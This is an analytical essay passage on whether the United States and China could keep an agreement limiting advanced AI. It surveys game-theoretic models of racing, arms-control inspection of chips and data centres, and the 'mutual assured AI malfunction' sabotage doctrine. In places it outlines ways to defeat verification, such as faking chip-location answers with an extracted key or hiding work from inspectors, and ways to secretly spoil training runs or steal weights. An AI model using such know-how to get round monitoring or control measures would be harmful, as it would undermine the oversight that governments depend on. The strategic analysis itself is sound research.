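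*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) derives much the same test from a simple model of two rival blocs. The most stable agreement is the one under which defecting first adds least to a bloc's chance of winning the race. A treaty that leaves both sides with large stocks of idle chips does badly on this test, even if both signed it sincerely.

### Acting before the other side gets stronger

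A holder that expects to fall behind has a further reason to break the bargain, even if its rival has never cheated. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell asked why states that know each other's strength still go to war. Fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over, so some settlement would always leave both better off than war would.

He answers that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself. Suppose A is the stronger side today and B will be the stronger side next year. To stop A from attacking now, B has to offer at least as much as A could win by force. B can promise A a generous share for years to come, but once B is stronger it will want more, and no court can hold it to its promise. A foresees this, so it fights while it is still stronger.

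Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and A's chance of winning will fall from 60 per cent today to 25 per cent next year. By fighting now, A can expect 48 per cent of the original prize (0.6 × 0.8). If A waits, B could take 60 per cent by force (0.75 × 0.8) and will not settle for less, which leaves A with 40 per cent. So A attacks. If A's chance were going to fall only to 40 per cent, B could demand just 48 per cent, and A would do better to wait and keep 52 per cent. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting.

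Under this rule, nuclear weapons should prevent most wars of this kind. If war destroyed half of everything at stake, no shift in power could make an attack worthwhile. But a holder that fears decline can start a secret AI programme instead of a war. It would lose far less that way, so a much smaller expected shift might provoke it to do so. Suppose Chinese planners see that American data centres, all legal under the bargain, will double in capacity within a year. The American president may honestly promise never to use them for a breakout, but cannot commit the next president to that promise.

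Powell also looks at bargains over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. The political scientist James Fearon had shown that a state will give up such territory piece by piece without fighting, as long as each piece changes the balance of power only slightly. Bargaining over something like a mountain pass can lead to war because the pass gives its new owner a sudden advantage. Powell adds that if war always destroys a fixed share of the prize, that advantage has to be fairly large to cause a war.

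Limits on computing power are a bargain of the same kind. If AI improves smoothly as computing power grows, the holders can adjust their limits gradually. But if there is a threshold, such as AI that can do AI research without people, a holder that expects its rival to reach it first has a strong reason to break the limits early.

One objection is that a rising state can choose to limit its own rise. Chadefaux (2011) points out in *Bargaining over power* that states often create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes to calm a worried rival. A holder could likewise choose not to build data centres, though this would help only if the rival could see that they were not being built.

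In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. The threat of preventive war deters this investment and keeps the peace when everyone can see it. But if a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon, and the rival may strike first on weak evidence, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over a weapons programme that did not exist. A holder that had not cheated could therefore still lose its bargain because it could not prove its compliance.

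Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts in the balance of power caused by economic growth "exceedingly rare". *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the political science blog Political Violence at a Glance, uses their work on hidden arming to argue for worrying less about an American preventive war against China. Getting nuclear weapons is one of the easiest ways to shift the balance quickly, and China already has them. But AI agents could offer another way to cause a shift that large, and they could also make economic growth much less gradual.

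Learning more about a rival can also lead to war. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned what Hitler wanted. If inspections convinced one holder that the other would be far ahead in two years, the first might break the bargain sooner.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute the assumption made so far that a decisive advantage is worth having. They accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs held by people who favour a race. The first is that the first state with superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work) would gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments know this. They then try to show that racing is self-defeating under these assumptions.

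The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war. If the American project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, Beijing might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety. If China could steal the work, it could keep up without attacking, so the plan would still fail.

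A holder that broke the bargain would also risk losing control of its AI. AI could overwhelm every other military only if it improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would keep pace. But fast improvement also makes control hardest, because methods that worked on last month's system may fail on this month's. Even if the winner kept control, the few people running the system would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over foreign armies.

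In the model, all three dangers lower W. If W falls far enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees even a one-in-eight chance that its rival will hold back. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, concludes that states can tolerate less perfect verification the worse a race would be.

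This argument is powerful, but it depends on how governments compare losing control of their AI with submitting to a rival. In the model with W = 10, if a holder considers the two equally bad and values both at 0, the chance of losing control must reach 70 per cent before W falls to 3, the value of keeping the bargain. If the holder considers loss of control far worse, say −25 a year, a 20 per cent chance is enough. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about their own survival and treat total defeat as a worst case, alongside human extinction. A government that thought this way would keep the bargain only if it saw a high risk of losing control.

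In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that building superintelligence would end in loss of control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the leaders rate both outcomes as equally terrible, they will build it despite the risk of losing control. To change their minds, a bargain would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent.

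In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that a race would be profoundly dangerous but are less sure that it would provoke an attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. Still, they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962 and could take similar risks again. If a potential cheat thinks an attack is unlikely, fear of war will do little to lower W.

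The domestic danger may not deter the people who make the decision. Katzke and Futerman are concerned with what a successful project would do to American democracy, but a president who wanted fewer constraints, or a ruling party that already accepts none, might see unlimited power at home as a benefit.

Fear can also weaken the punishment that the bargain depends on. A holder that greatly fears a race may discover a breakout and still prefer to stay behind rather than add to the danger by joining in. In the model's terms, P has fallen below S, and the threat to race is a bluff. Moderate fear strengthens a bargain because both sides dread the race that would follow a breach, but extreme fear on only one side could tempt the bolder holder to cheat, expecting that the other won't respond.

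### What the recent models add

Several formal models from 2026 combine these opposing forces. They differ on how much fear it takes to stop a race, but in two of them a bargain is hardest to keep when the rivals are nearly equal.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. Both pause without needing an agreement if they fear catastrophe enough, but race if they fear it too little. Racing is most likely when neither state has a clear lead.

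Between these extremes, Roussel and colleagues find a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, and a lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither side can then be confident that racing will be worthwhile.

Experimental evidence gives some support to the lopsided case. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move advances a player 1.5 steps instead of one, and the winner's prize is 25 times the prize for a single round. Falling behind makes players more likely to choose unsafe development. People playing for modest stakes are a weak guide to how governments behave, but the finding fits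 Powell's picture of a declining power that takes risks.

Detection matters more in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. They write about competing companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They assume that safety research advances at a steady speed and that disaster becomes possible once AI gets ahead of it. Two firms can stay safe by pacing themselves, and each threatens to race forever if it sees the other speed up. But progress stays hidden for a fixed time, during which a firm that cheats can build a lead. If safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, a firm that cheats undetected for two years gains a lead worth one year of full-speed work.

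When the risk of disaster is low, no threat can stop the firms from racing. At intermediate risk, restraint holds only if cheating stays hidden for less than a certain time. When the risk is high enough, restraint can hold however long cheating stays hidden, because getting ahead is too dangerous to be worth it. This supports Katzke and Futerman only when the risk is high, and even then the firms could race if each expected the other to.

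*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, reaches gloomier conclusions. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and both can keep racing until the disaster that is certain to come. If each firm sees a large enough chance that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every possible outcome is such a race. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can even do harm, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first. Detection helps only when it becomes faster still.

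The closest model to an AI condominium is in the economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which considers a three-year pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because it has been learning mostly from the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, however, so a follower that cheated later would catch up faster. By month 24, it would need less than six months.

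As this warning time shrinks, deterring a breakout takes more monitoring, which costs more money. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the pause worthwhile until at least month 31.8, while doubling it would mean the countries never agreed to a pause. At the start, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating by making it unprofitable. A country that also wanted to feel safe would have to pay for a much higher chance of detection.

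Gan's pause is much more fragile between near equals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months, which is too little warning for any agreement to hold in the example. If the two start level, no agreement holds if a six-month lead is decisive, but one can last about a year if it takes a twelve-month lead.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs, so none of these dates is a forecast. The mechanism is more believable than the dates, and it adds to Powell's account, in which a state acts because it expects the balance to shift. In Gan's model, the bargain becomes less safe each month even though both sides comply and the visible gap between their AI systems stays the same, because the chips for a breakout are piling up. A limit on AI agents without a limit on computing power would have this weakness.

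If Leopoldo Nuti is right, nuclear parity pushed the superpowers towards cooperation. But parity in AI would have that effect only if both holders believed that nobody could win.

### How likely is a decisive advantage?

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive advantage. AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals can match gradual gains. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed enemy from retaliating.

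People who expect such an advantage usually point first to automated AI research, which Drexler also thought could open a large gap between first and second place. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that rapidly self-improving systems could leave middle powers such as Japan and India permanently behind. A rival holder would start much closer to the lead, but it would face the same problem if it had made no progress while the cheat advanced quickly. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues go further and think advanced AI might locate missile submarines and mobile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence.

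Sceptics doubt both the leap and its military effect. Fearon, again cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Brilliant designs still have to be procured and produced, and a new missile defence would take time to build and be visible during construction. Segal points out that superintelligence is not certain to arrive. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two of Rendall's co-authors had already criticised the idea of a decisive advantage, partly because spies might soon copy whatever the leader had built.

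The model assumes that a decisive advantage lasts for ever, so the point about spies matters a great deal. If instead the rival catches up after five years and an open race follows, then with W = 10 and d = 0.9 the bargain holds as long as the chance of success is below 48 per cent, up from 20. If the rival catches up after two years, a holder does not gain by breaking out even if it is certain to succeed. This assumes that the cheat cannot use those two years to make its lead permanent.

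In Gan's model, too, a lead is not always decisive. In one run, a follower secretly overtakes a paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the highest level of AI first, because it has more computing power and the follower no longer has anyone to copy. The follower would gain from breaking out only if it could do something useful with its temporary lead.

The sceptics have the better case on nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to find nearly every submarine and launcher on the first attempt, and could lose several cities if it missed even a few. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, and the victim would have been moving, hiding and adding to its forces for decades. The speed of AI progress is much harder to judge, and the case for a decisive lead is stronger on that question.

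A government can be tempted to break the bargain even if it thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely. With the numbers used here, a one-in-five chance is enough, or one in ten if the prize is twice as large. Promises of total dominance for the winner therefore make a breakout more attractive, even to leaders who only partly believe them.

The two holders may also misjudge each other. Suppose Washington puts the chance at 5 per cent and does not plan to break out, but Beijing believes Washington puts it at 40 per cent. Beijing will then prepare for a breakout by Washington, and those preparations will look much like a breakout by Beijing.

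## Could inspection or threats of sabotage stop a secret breakout?

Two powers that suspect each other of preparing a breakout could admit each other's inspectors, or each could threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. Inspection has a long record in arms control, much of it discouraging. Sabotaging AI projects to keep the peace is still mostly a theory, though its best-known advocates think great powers will do it whether or not anyone plans for it.

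### What inspectors learn by accident

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explained nuclear cooperation as collusion, have also studied why rivals so seldom agree to limit their own weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), they find that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect wherever it likes. But inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn about whatever is nearby.

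In their model, a deal has to meet two requirements. The chance of detection must be high enough to deter cheating, but the inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather use the information in a war or an arms race than keep the deal. Suppose it takes a 70 per cent chance of detection to deter cheating. A deal is possible if the inspected state can safely allow inspections that give an 80 per cent chance, but not if it can safely allow only 50 per cent, even though both sides would be better off with a deal.

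Without the second requirement, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. If a breakout stays hidden for a year, a one-in-five chance of a decisive advantage can be enough to break an AI bargain. But if the rival discovers the breakout on the first day, the cheater gets only an open race, which it could have had without signing anything. In principle, then, perfect inspection could protect even a bargain over a war-winning technology, as long as each holder could survive it.

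Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein thought he could not cooperate fully without endangering himself, because the office that had hidden the programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

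Inspection can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch it in the dockyard. They failed to limit air and land forces, where limits would have required inspection. Britain resisted inspection partly because it did not want France to find out how low its stocks had run. A holder with fewer working AI chips than its rival believed would have the same reason to keep inspectors away.

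Inspections can sometimes be designed to avoid this problem. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not itself accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty instead relied on more limited visits and, at one Soviet factory, a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the risk acceptable.

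### From chips to algorithms

Vaynman is pessimistic about doing the same for AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, and civilian and military versions can be almost identical, so an inspector who learned enough to check a limit could also learn commercial and military secrets. An inspector in a nuclear power station, by contrast, learns little about the host's tanks and aircraft.

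The holders of a condominium would need to know less than this suggests. Both would keep AI agents, so neither would have to prove that it has none. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because one hidden bomb matters less to a state that already faces a hundred. Each holder would mainly need to know whether the other has far more computing power than it admits, and whether it is using that power for a sudden leap, such as fully automated AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power by counting chips, without learning whether a bank or an air force uses them.

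Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume the cheating government has ample money and skill. They still think inspectors could probably verify many kinds of agreement soon, given enough political will and physical access, although most technical methods need years more development. How well inspection would work depends on what inspectors are looking for.

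**Chips** are the easiest to monitor. Inspectors could start now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras that might reveal a removal the same day. Chips that were never counted could stay hidden for years, so the count has to begin at the few factories that make them. Future chips could also be located by having them answer signals from servers in known places, since the delay would show roughly how far away each chip was. This would reveal little besides a chip's general location, but a government that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers.

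**Large data centres** are hard to hide. They use enormous amounts of power, give off heat and take many months to build, so a rival with satellites gets a long warning. But satellites cannot show what work is going on inside. Developers can also spread one job over many buildings. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with as few as 5,000 chips, so they would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Inspectors inside a data centre would see its cooling, power supply and guards, and this information could help someone plan an attack.

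**Training runs**, the long computations that produce new models, leave fainter traces. Power use gives some hint of what the chips are doing, but a determined government could disguise it. Scher and Thiergart suggest auditing records of how the chips were used. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for 6.9 million of them, and inspectors confirm this by repeating a sample of the work, the remaining 300,000 are too few for a forbidden run that needs 5 million. The audit would catch cheating only after the month had ended. It would also expose code and data unless the inspectors repeated the work in a computing centre that both governments trusted, and no such centre exists.

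A simpler method comes close to the missile sensor. Inspectors could require the chips to sit in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections would carry enough data to answer users' questions in text but not enough to train a large model across many groups. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see the code.

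That limit would not stop every breakout. A hidden programme might consist of thousands of existing agents doing AI research, and these could run over slow connections. The agents would still need to train models to test their ideas, so the limit would slow their work without stopping it. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover the everyday use of models as well as their training.

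**Model weights**, the numbers a model learns in training, are a file that someone can copy, and nothing on the outside of a drive shows that it holds a copy. Inspectors could check that the model they are testing is the one in use by running it inside a protected part of a chip, where only code approved by both sides can run and neither side sees the other's secrets. The check might be quick, but today's chips may not withstand a government's hackers, and tests still cannot establish many of the things a rival would most want to know. A leak would be disastrous for the host, since anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the agent. Scher and Thiergart suggest locking the weights inside a data centre and closely monitoring how people use them there.

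**Algorithms** are the hardest to inspect, because a better way of training a model may exist only in a few researchers' heads and some lines of code. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had needed much less money and equipment than its American rivals. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a report that R1 surprised senior American officials. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could help, but a rival might learn of an advance only when it saw the finished model. A holder that showed inspectors its best methods would also give away its lead.

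Inspection works best on physical things such as chips, but a limit on chips protects the bargain only while a breakout needs many of them. As algorithms improve, the same result takes fewer chips, so inspectors would have to visit smaller and smaller sites and might eventually need to see the code.

Hendrycks and his co-authors, whose main proposal is sabotage, suggest that an AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could ease the trade-off in the same way, provided that both sides trust it and neither can infiltrate it. Iraq's experience with the CIA is a warning. Each holder would have to be sure that the AI inspector was not leaking secrets to the other side and that the host had not kept it from detecting violations.

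### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their theory "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

Suppose American engineers are close to building superintelligence. If they succeed and keep control of it, China faces a rival that might be able to neutralize its nuclear weapons. If they lose control, China is in danger along with everyone else. Chinese leaders therefore have reason to stop the project, whichever outcome is more likely. They also have the means, because the project depends on software, staff and power supplies that a capable government can attack. American leaders can foresee this, so they should expect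 to lose the project before it succeeds, which gives them less reason to start it. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese project.

The trigger for an attack is a project that could give one state a monopoly on power. Hendrycks and his co-authors' main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Ordinary consumer services are not supposed to trigger one.

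An attacker would start with the mildest measures:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and break into its staff's devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly steal the weights, spoil a training run or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable enough for this to look like bad luck.
3. Open cyberattacks delete code or disable data centres and the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or saboteurs physically destroy those sites.
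5. The attacker strikes many data centres at once, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

A government could try to protect its project by putting it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. They want the powers to agree not to build underground, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

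A government has reason to hesitate before attacking, since its own data centres are also vulnerable and a missile strike could start a war. It would do better to leave harmless projects alone, make clear which ones it will not tolerate and use the mildest measure that works. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation great powers are already in, not recommending attacks.

They combine deterrence with denial because threats can restrain governments that have a lot to lose, but not terrorists or reckless regimes. They want the great powers to keep dangerous AI from those groups by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and not publishing the weights of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Denial also protects deterrence, because an understanding between Washington and Beijing about what each will tolerate is of little use if a third party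 with a large stock of chips ignores it. The great powers could use the same chip registers to check each other and to find out which chips had gone missing.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, but a condominium would also have to deny advanced AI to countries like France and Japan. Their argument also gives outsiders a reason to attack the holders. If a state may sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, Russia could use the same argument to justify sabotaging a joint American and Chinese bid, and it has capable hackers and missiles even without a leading AI industry.

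### Would the threat work?

AI progress comes in small steps, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that China would know at which step to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that fully automated AI research is a clear enough line. They add that deterrence can work even with some vagueness. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

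The example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a power outage across the United States, but a laboratory can hand over its research to AI gradually. If three people still approved every experiment the agents proposed, a foreign intelligence service would have to judge whether those people controlled the research or approved it as a formality.

Arnold thinks a government could easily misjudge whether a rival is attempting a breakout. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and take it for a breakout. They might also miss a real one that relied on a new design or was spread over many laboratories. If each side feared that the other was about to misjudge it, both would be under pressure to attack first. Spying would not calm them, because spies who check on a rival's progress can also steal its work.

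Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. On progress that needs little computing power, *Superintelligence Strategy* reports a 96.5 per cent correlation between the computing power behind AI models and their overall capabilities. That is good evidence that chips are worth watching, but it comes from models whose developers had no need to hide. A government trying to escape notice would focus on the rare methods that need fewer chips.

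Even a visible breakout may move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's objection that automated research could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks. They think months or years more likely, and say governments could choose an earlier line if that proved too optimistic. Nobody has seen such a process, so the cautious course would be to set the line early, while people still do much of the research, though this would catch more harmless projects.

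The most serious objection is that the threat of sabotage may not be credible. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could also promise massive retaliation, protect its data centres and hide its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that did all this would reveal its hostile intentions and lose time and money it could have spent on research. They may be right, but knowing those intentions would help the state's rivals only if they could still do something about them.

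Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing its programme. If a rival sabotages the programme, the state may be no worse off than if it had given the programme up.

Suppose again that a holder gains from a year-long secret breakout if its chance of success is above about 20 per cent. If the chance would be 40 per cent without sabotage, deterring the holder requires sabotage that stops just over half of the attempts that would have succeeded. This assumes that failure leads to an open race. If the two sides instead return to the bargain after the sabotage, the cheat loses only its project and can try again. Deterrence then requires a further penalty, unless the project was very expensive.

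Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without preventing every attempt, because it slows a determined state and pushes it towards less risky methods. That would help in a race with no agreement, but it is less reassuring for a holder that has kept to its own limits and will be far behind if the sabotage fails.

### Inspectors and targets

The threat of sabotage could make inspection more acceptable. A government that expects rivals to attack any suspicious data centre has good reason to show that its own are harmless, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to give each power leverage to demand this of the others. Inspectors could then prevent the mistake in Arnold's example by finding out what the stockpiled chips were for. Sabotage also gives a frightened holder an alternative to racing. A holder that thinks a race would be catastrophic may be bluffing when it threatens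 to join one, but it might well be willing to disable the project that would start it.

But inspection also makes sabotage easier. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that openness may calm a rival's suspicions but also help it attack. Coe and Vaynman saw this danger in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which gave inspectors good access to reactors and enrichment plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. The United States might have learned from visits to those bases what to hit in a later war. Any government that receives inspectors will remember that the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

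Some inspections of AI facilities would make sabotage easier than others. The other side can already locate the largest data centres by satellite, so letting its inspectors count the chips inside reveals little more. A tour of the cooling system would be more useful to an attacker. Access to the software could be worse still, because an inspector who can read the training code may learn how to sabotage the training without anyone noticing.

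Supporters of MAIM could answer that this is no defect, since they want each side to remain vulnerable. But the vulnerability would have to be limited to forbidden projects, and it is hard to see how it could be. Malware that can ruin a secret training run can probably also disable the agents that a holder keeps legally and may rely on for its defence. A holder could use such malware to cripple all of its rival's AI, then break out while the rival was rebuilding.

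Secret sabotage would also damage trust in the inspectors. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. If a Chinese run failed a week after an American visit, Beijing would have to ask whether the visitors had caused it, and an innocent fault might end the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out, but holders that must keep working together need to know who, if anyone, caused a failure. A channel for the two governments to report AI incidents could help them find out.

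Some researchers at RAND would rely less on vulnerability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make AI systems and their supporting industries resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. A resilient holder has less to fear from what inspectors learn, but it is also harder to stop if it cheats, so the other holders would need to catch a breakout earlier.

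Inspection and the threat of sabotage work best together if inspectors check only physical things and any sabotage is done openly. The holders could register chips from the factory onwards, put cameras in data centres and limit the connections between groups of chips, without letting inspectors see weights or algorithms. If one holder found an undeclared site, it could demand a visit within days and disable the site only if the other refused. Hendrycks and his co-authors also mention joint off-switches, which might let the powers shut down a project without malware or missiles, though each holder would worry that the other might use the switch in a war.

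Inspection and threats of sabotage would make a large breakout, with tens of thousands of hidden chips, slow and risky. They would do much less to stop a small team that had found a way to use only a few thousand.

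## Do the United States and China meet the conditions today?

The United States and China now hold talks on AI, but they have not agreed to limit it or to keep it from others. When Washington and Moscow began to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons, each could already do the other terrible damage, and both feared new nuclear states. Their diplomats talked regularly and settled their main quarrel over West Germany, an American ally. In late 2026, Washington and Beijing share some fears and have some new, untested channels for communication. But the balance between them is lopsided, and Taiwan is a much harder problem than West Germany was.

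### The balance in AI

China has much less computing power than the United States. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Its analysis, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put Horinger's capacity at about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

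Comparing two buildings is an imperfect way to compare two countries, since China could spread its chips over more sites and Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. While defending American export controls, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with Beijing, said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A few weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). That is a real advance, although using chips to answer users' questions is easier than using them to train a new model.

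The gap between the models is much smaller, with the best Chinese models some months behind the best public American ones. In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, but gave only selected institutions access because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written a month before the May summit in Beijing, reports that Anthropic's founder expected Chinese developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so comparing public models may understate their lead.

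The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in model ability, which makes it hard to find a fair limit. If both countries froze their computing power today, the United States would keep a huge advantage and China would lose its chance to catch up. If they froze the abilities of their models instead, China would stay only a few months behind, and the United States could no longer use its extra chips to build better models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem because it did not limit either superpower's arsenal.

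### Bargain now or after parity?

*Before parity* draws a discouraging lesson from nuclear history. It compares China to the Soviet Union and argues that there can be no credible talks on governing and controlling AI until Beijing has comparable capabilities.

A government that is behind has good reason to wait, because limits agreed today would tend to keep it behind and it has little to offer in return. In 1946 the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bomb, rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, and it tested its own bomb three years later. China has long taken a similar position on nuclear arms limits. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that Beijing talks of stability to extend the trade truce, hold off new export controls and buy time.

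The record does not show that the rivals must be equal, though. When Washington and Moscow agreed on the central text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1966, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, and that was enough to make the Americans want a deal. China may likewise need only enough AI to be sure that the United States cannot overwhelm it. With models a few months behind and a nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack, it may already be close. Planners could at least count missiles, but nobody can say how much AI is enough. If AI research becomes fully automated, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

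Parity could also make a bargain less stable after it is signed. In Gan's model of an AI pause, agreements are hardest to keep between near equals, because a cheater needs little time to get ahead. So China may be unwilling to bargain while it is far behind, and both sides may be tempted to cheat once it has caught up.

*Before parity* nevertheless urges Washington to use its lead while it lasts. It recommends that the United States repeat its warnings against attacks on civilian infrastructure and promise not to launch any itself. It also proposes that the owner of any model well beyond the state of the art hold it back for a time so that defenders can catch up. Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model ever took the lead. The two governments would declare a joint interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities from non-state groups, partly through safeguards built into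 hardware. Washington would offer deeper cooperation only if China's conduct in cyberspace measurably improved.

The United States could also bargain by letting important Chinese companies use Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, and the companies' use of the model would be capped. This offer would be very valuable to a Chinese bank this year, but worth almost nothing once a Chinese laboratory had an equivalent model. The best argument for bargaining early is that the leader's concessions lose value as its rival catches up.

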